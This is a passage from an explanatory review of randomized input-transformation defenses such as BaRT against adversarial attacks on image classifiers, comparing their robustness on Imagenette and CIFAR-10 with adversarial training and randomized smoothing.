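Each search ran for at most 160 trials and took about two days. Bayesian optimization can't easily handle whole numbers, so the team compared values of k separately. After several searches they kept 18 transform types, with k = 14, and trained the final network on the full training set. Eleven of the 18 do not appear in the copy of BaRT that they attacked earlier. They dropped all eight colour-space and greyscale transforms, as well as the swirl and the crop.

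The tuning worked against ordinary attacks. The differentiable copy of BaRT had kept 26% accuracy after 40 steps of PGD with EOT and exact gradients, while the tuned barrage kept 82% after 50 steps of standard EOT with the same budget. The tests differed in some details, including the network, but those differences probably don't explain a 56-point gap. So bad settings can't explain why the tuned barrage fell to 6.3% under the full attack.

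A better barrage may exist than the one the search found. With 200 images, chance alone can move a trial's accuracy by about seven points either way, and 160 trials cover little of a 33-dimensional space. A more serious problem is that each trial used only 100 attack steps, while the full attack needs more than 1,000 before accuracy levels off. The search may therefore have favoured settings that slow an attack down over settings that leave no adversarial examples to find. A search with a longer attack in each trial might find different settings, but it would take at least ten times as long.

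### Single groups and longer chains

Sitawarin and colleagues also tested each group of transforms alone on Imagenette, using an attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step. The accuracy figures are in percent.

| Group | Candidate types | Types kept in the final defense | Clean accuracy, group alone | Accuracy under attack, group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | 7 | 3 | 80.9 | 8.4 |
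| Lossy compression | 3 | 3 | 83.6 | 3.6 |
| Geometric | 5 | 3 | 88.4 | 0.8 |
| Colour space | 8 | 0 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Blur | 4 | 3 | 97.3 | 0.0 |
| Edge detection | 2 | 2 | 97.6 | 0.0 |
| Stylisation (contrast, sharpness and similar) | 4 | 4 | 98.3 | 0.0 |

The transform groups that kept some accuracy under attack also reduced accuracy on clean images the most. Sitawarin and colleagues expect even these groups to fall to zero accuracy with more attack steps, so the ranking is of little use to a defender.

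The table helps in judging Raff's claim that many weak transforms make one strong defense. No single group of transforms kept more than 8.4%, while the complete tuned barrage kept 59.6% against an attack with the same number of steps and draws but a different optimizer. Combining the groups therefore made the search much harder. But a longer search with momentum brought the barrage down to 6.3%, about where noise injection alone had been after 200 steps.

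When the tuning was repeated on CIFAR-10 with different chain lengths k, longer chains generally raised accuracy under attack and lowered it on clean images. Some of the gain may again come from slowing the attack, since longer chains make the gradients noisier.

Short chains of transforms provided almost no robustness on Imagenette. Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's transforms and trained the network on the transformed images. The network classified more than 90% of clean images correctly, but an attack with 200 steps and no EOT succeeded nearly every time. The attack's perturbation budget was 8/255, half of what Sitawarin's team allowed.

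### Against adversarially trained networks

BaRT's reputation was based on a comparison with a weak adversarially trained network. Sitawarin's team compared their tuned barrage with two stronger adversarially trained networks, one trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues and the other with TRADES, a variant that penalises a network when its output changes under attack. The perturbation budget was 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

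| Defense | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 78.3 | 37.1 | 81.9 | 45.3 |
| TRADES | 87.4 | 33.2 | 81.3 | 46.9 |
| Tuned barrage | 89.0 | 6.3 | 81.1 | 29.9 |
| Barrage with adversarial training | 88.8 | 8.7 | 80.7 | 41.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the tuned barrage had lower accuracy than both adversarially trained networks, on clean images and under attack. On Imagenette, it had the best clean accuracy of the defended networks, beating TRADES by less than two points, but its accuracy under attack was 27 points lower than that of TRADES. The barrage also runs the network on 20 copies of every image, while the adversarially trained networks need a single pass.

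The attack still fooled the better of the two adversarially trained networks on 63% of Imagenette pictures, so they are hardly secure either. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes adversarial training as unbroken but not robust enough, which fits these figures. The figures come from small networks tested in 2022, so they show how the methods compared at the time, not the best that adversarial training can do.

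### Learning to ignore the transforms

For their toy problem, in which retraining undid the gain from noise, Gao and colleagues define the rate of invariance as the probability that the defended classifier gives the same label as the undefended one. They prove that robust accuracy strictly falls as retraining and majority voting raise this rate, and that it returns to the undefended level when the rate reaches one. The proof covers only that one-dimensional problem with added Gaussian noise, and an attacker whose budget can push half the data across the decision boundary. It does not cover a chain of blurs, flips and JPEG compression, so the theorem describes a mechanism that may weaken a barrage but sets no limit on a barrage's robustness.

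The results for single groups of transforms fit the mechanism. With blur, edge detection or stylisation alone, the network did better on clean images than the undefended network, so it had learned to cope with those transforms. The attack succeeded on every image in these cases.

Gao's team also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 using Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They ran the same targeted attack before and after training the network on noisy images. The figures are in percent.

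| σ | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4 | 83.6 | 52.1 | 63.1 |
| 0.25 | 14.7 | 77.9 | 1.1 | 29.5 |
| 0.50 | 12.3 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| 1.00 | 10.1 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 12.3 |

At every noise level, the attack succeeded more often after training, as the theorem predicts. But the "before" columns make the loss of protection look larger than it was, because at the higher noise levels the untrained network was close to guessing (10% accuracy with ten classes), and an attacker can hardly control the output of a network that barely responds to the image. After training, strong noise still stopped most of these targeted attacks.

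In their tests of BaRT's transforms, Gao and colleagues found that robustness dropped a great deal before the network regained most of its clean accuracy, so stopping the training early doesn't give a good compromise between the two.

### Why CIFAR-10 looks better than Imagenette

Sitawarin and colleagues don't explain why the tuned barrage kept so much more accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the explanations that follow are conjecture.

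The smaller budget on CIFAR-10 must account for some of the barrage's 24-point gain from one dataset to the other, but probably not all of it, because the network trained with Mądry's method gained only eight points. Gao's attack also succeeded nearly every time on Imagenette with a budget of 8/255, although against much shorter chains.

Image size may matter more. An Imagenette image has 150,528 pixel values, 49 times as many as the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker who gains a little from each value, averaged over the random draws, therefore has more values to gain from.

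Networks also tolerate the transforms more easily on large images. According to *stochastic preprocessing defenses*, the code release for Gao's paper, an Imagenette network trained with noise of σ = 0.5 reaches 92.4% accuracy, against 96.3% for one trained without noise. On CIFAR-10's smaller images, the same noise level left accuracy at 71.1%. Objects in a large image cover many pixels, so the network can average out much of the noise. The tuned barrage also lowered clean accuracy less on Imagenette, by six points against 14 on CIFAR-10. If a defense protects less once the network tolerates its transforms, as Gao's team argues, a barrage should protect large images less.

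Noisy gradients seem to have played a much smaller part on CIFAR-10. Standard EOT reduced accuracy to 33.8%, and the full attack lowered it by only four more points, compared with 64 on Imagenette. The CIFAR-10 barrage may therefore have some real robustness, though both attacks could have missed the same weaknesses.

Two fairly simple experiments could separate these causes. Researchers could attack the Imagenette barrage with a budget of 8/255, and they could shrink the Imagenette pictures to 32 pixels and repeat the tuning.

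### Training the barrage on its own adversarial examples

Sitawarin and colleagues combined the tuned barrage with adversarial training, using adversarial examples generated by their own new attack with 50 steps per image. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attack from 29.9% to 41.3%, still four points below Mądry's method, and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point. On Imagenette, accuracy under attack rose only from 6.3% to 8.7%.

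They blame the attack used in training, because 50 steps are too few to produce strong adversarial examples against this defense. Without momentum, their attack still left the Imagenette barrage at 80% accuracy after 50 steps, so a network training on such images would already classify most of them correctly. Adversarial training did help on CIFAR-10, where the barrage was easier to attack, which supports this explanation.

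Training against a 1,000-step attack might therefore make a barrage robust, but it needed too much computation for Sitawarin and colleagues to try on Imagenette. With about 9,500 training images, 70 passes and ten draws per attack step, it would require about 6.6 billion gradients, compared with 6.6 million for ordinary adversarial training with ten steps. At 1,000 gradients per second, that would take 77 days instead of two hours. A well-equipped laboratory could do this for a small dataset, but hardly for ImageNet, which has more than 100 times as many images. A much faster attack would make such training more practical, but it would also help attackers.

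Training against perturbations that survive random transforms predates the tuned barrage. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports small gains of 2.5 points on MNIST, 3.7 on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on a reduced ImageNet. The gain is again smaller on large images than on CIFAR-10.

*Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024), a more recent defense, damages the image with random noise and missing pixels, repairs it with a generative model, and trains that model on adversarial examples. In its experiments, stronger transforms destroy more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. Because the adversarial training is applied to the repair model, the results don't show how much it could help a defense that uses a long chain of transforms.

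*DRIFT* (2025) lists BaRT with five transforms among its baselines and claims high clean accuracy and strong robustness for a new defense based on transformed inputs. Its tests used adaptive PGD and AutoAttack with 40 steps and a budget of 4/255. Such a test would be far too weak for a defense like the tuned barrage, which lost only seven points after 50 steps of standard EOT at four times that budget. Comparing the new defense's robustness with the 6.3% would require testing it against a much longer attack.

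A related approach chooses at random among whole networks. The 2023 paper on randomized ensembles identifies when this can help and proposes a way to train the networks for it. It also notes that other researchers had broken an earlier defense of this type.

Gao and colleagues would also keep randomness, but use it differently. They suggest splitting a task into independent parts, such as patches of a picture or different kinds of sensor data, and having the defense choose among them at random. If the network does well on each part and a perturbation for one doesn't work on another, the attacker has to defeat them all. The network could then recognise every part reliably without losing the protection. A barrage instead gives the same network randomly transformed versions of the same picture.

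### What Gaussian noise can prove

Attacks give only upper bounds on robustness. Certified defenses give a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within a given radius changes the label. *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* (2023) names randomized smoothing as a defense with such a guarantee on ImageNet.

The proof depends on overlap. Adding Gaussian noise to a picture produces a cloud of possible inputs around it. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud, but if the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The network can't treat the two clouds very differently, however badly it behaves, because they contain largely the same pictures. If it labels a share p of the noisy copies correctly before the attack, then afterwards the share is at least

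Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and ‖δ‖ is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The majority stays correct as long as this share is above one half, which gives a safe radius of

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. In practice the defender estimates p from many noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

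The radius is small compared with the attack budgets in this debate. If an attacker spreads a total change of 0.64 evenly over a 224 × 224 colour picture, each pixel value moves by about 0.4/255. Covering every perturbation within a budget of 16/255 at the same p would require noise with a standard deviation 19 times the full range of pixel values. Even modest noise lowers accuracy. Gao and colleagues list ImageNet networks trained for smoothing at 67% accuracy with σ = 0.25 and 57% with σ = 0.5, while an ordinary network of the same design reaches 76%.

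A mixed barrage has no such proof because its possible outputs for a clean picture and an attacked one need not overlap. Suppose the only transform is a random horizontal flip. Each picture then has two possible outputs, and the two pairs usually have no image in common. A network could label the clean pair correctly and the attacked pair wrongly every time. Whether it does depends on the network, so the transforms alone can't guarantee robustness. Crops, blurs and colour changes have the same problem. Noise that changes only some of the pixels doesn't solve it, since the other pixels still contain the attacker's changes.

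A defender could get a guarantee by always adding Gaussian noise before running the barrage. The proof allows any processing after the noise, so the transforms would count as part of the network. But the guarantee would come entirely from the noise. The other transforms could affect it only through p, and any that made the picture harder to recognise would shrink the radius.
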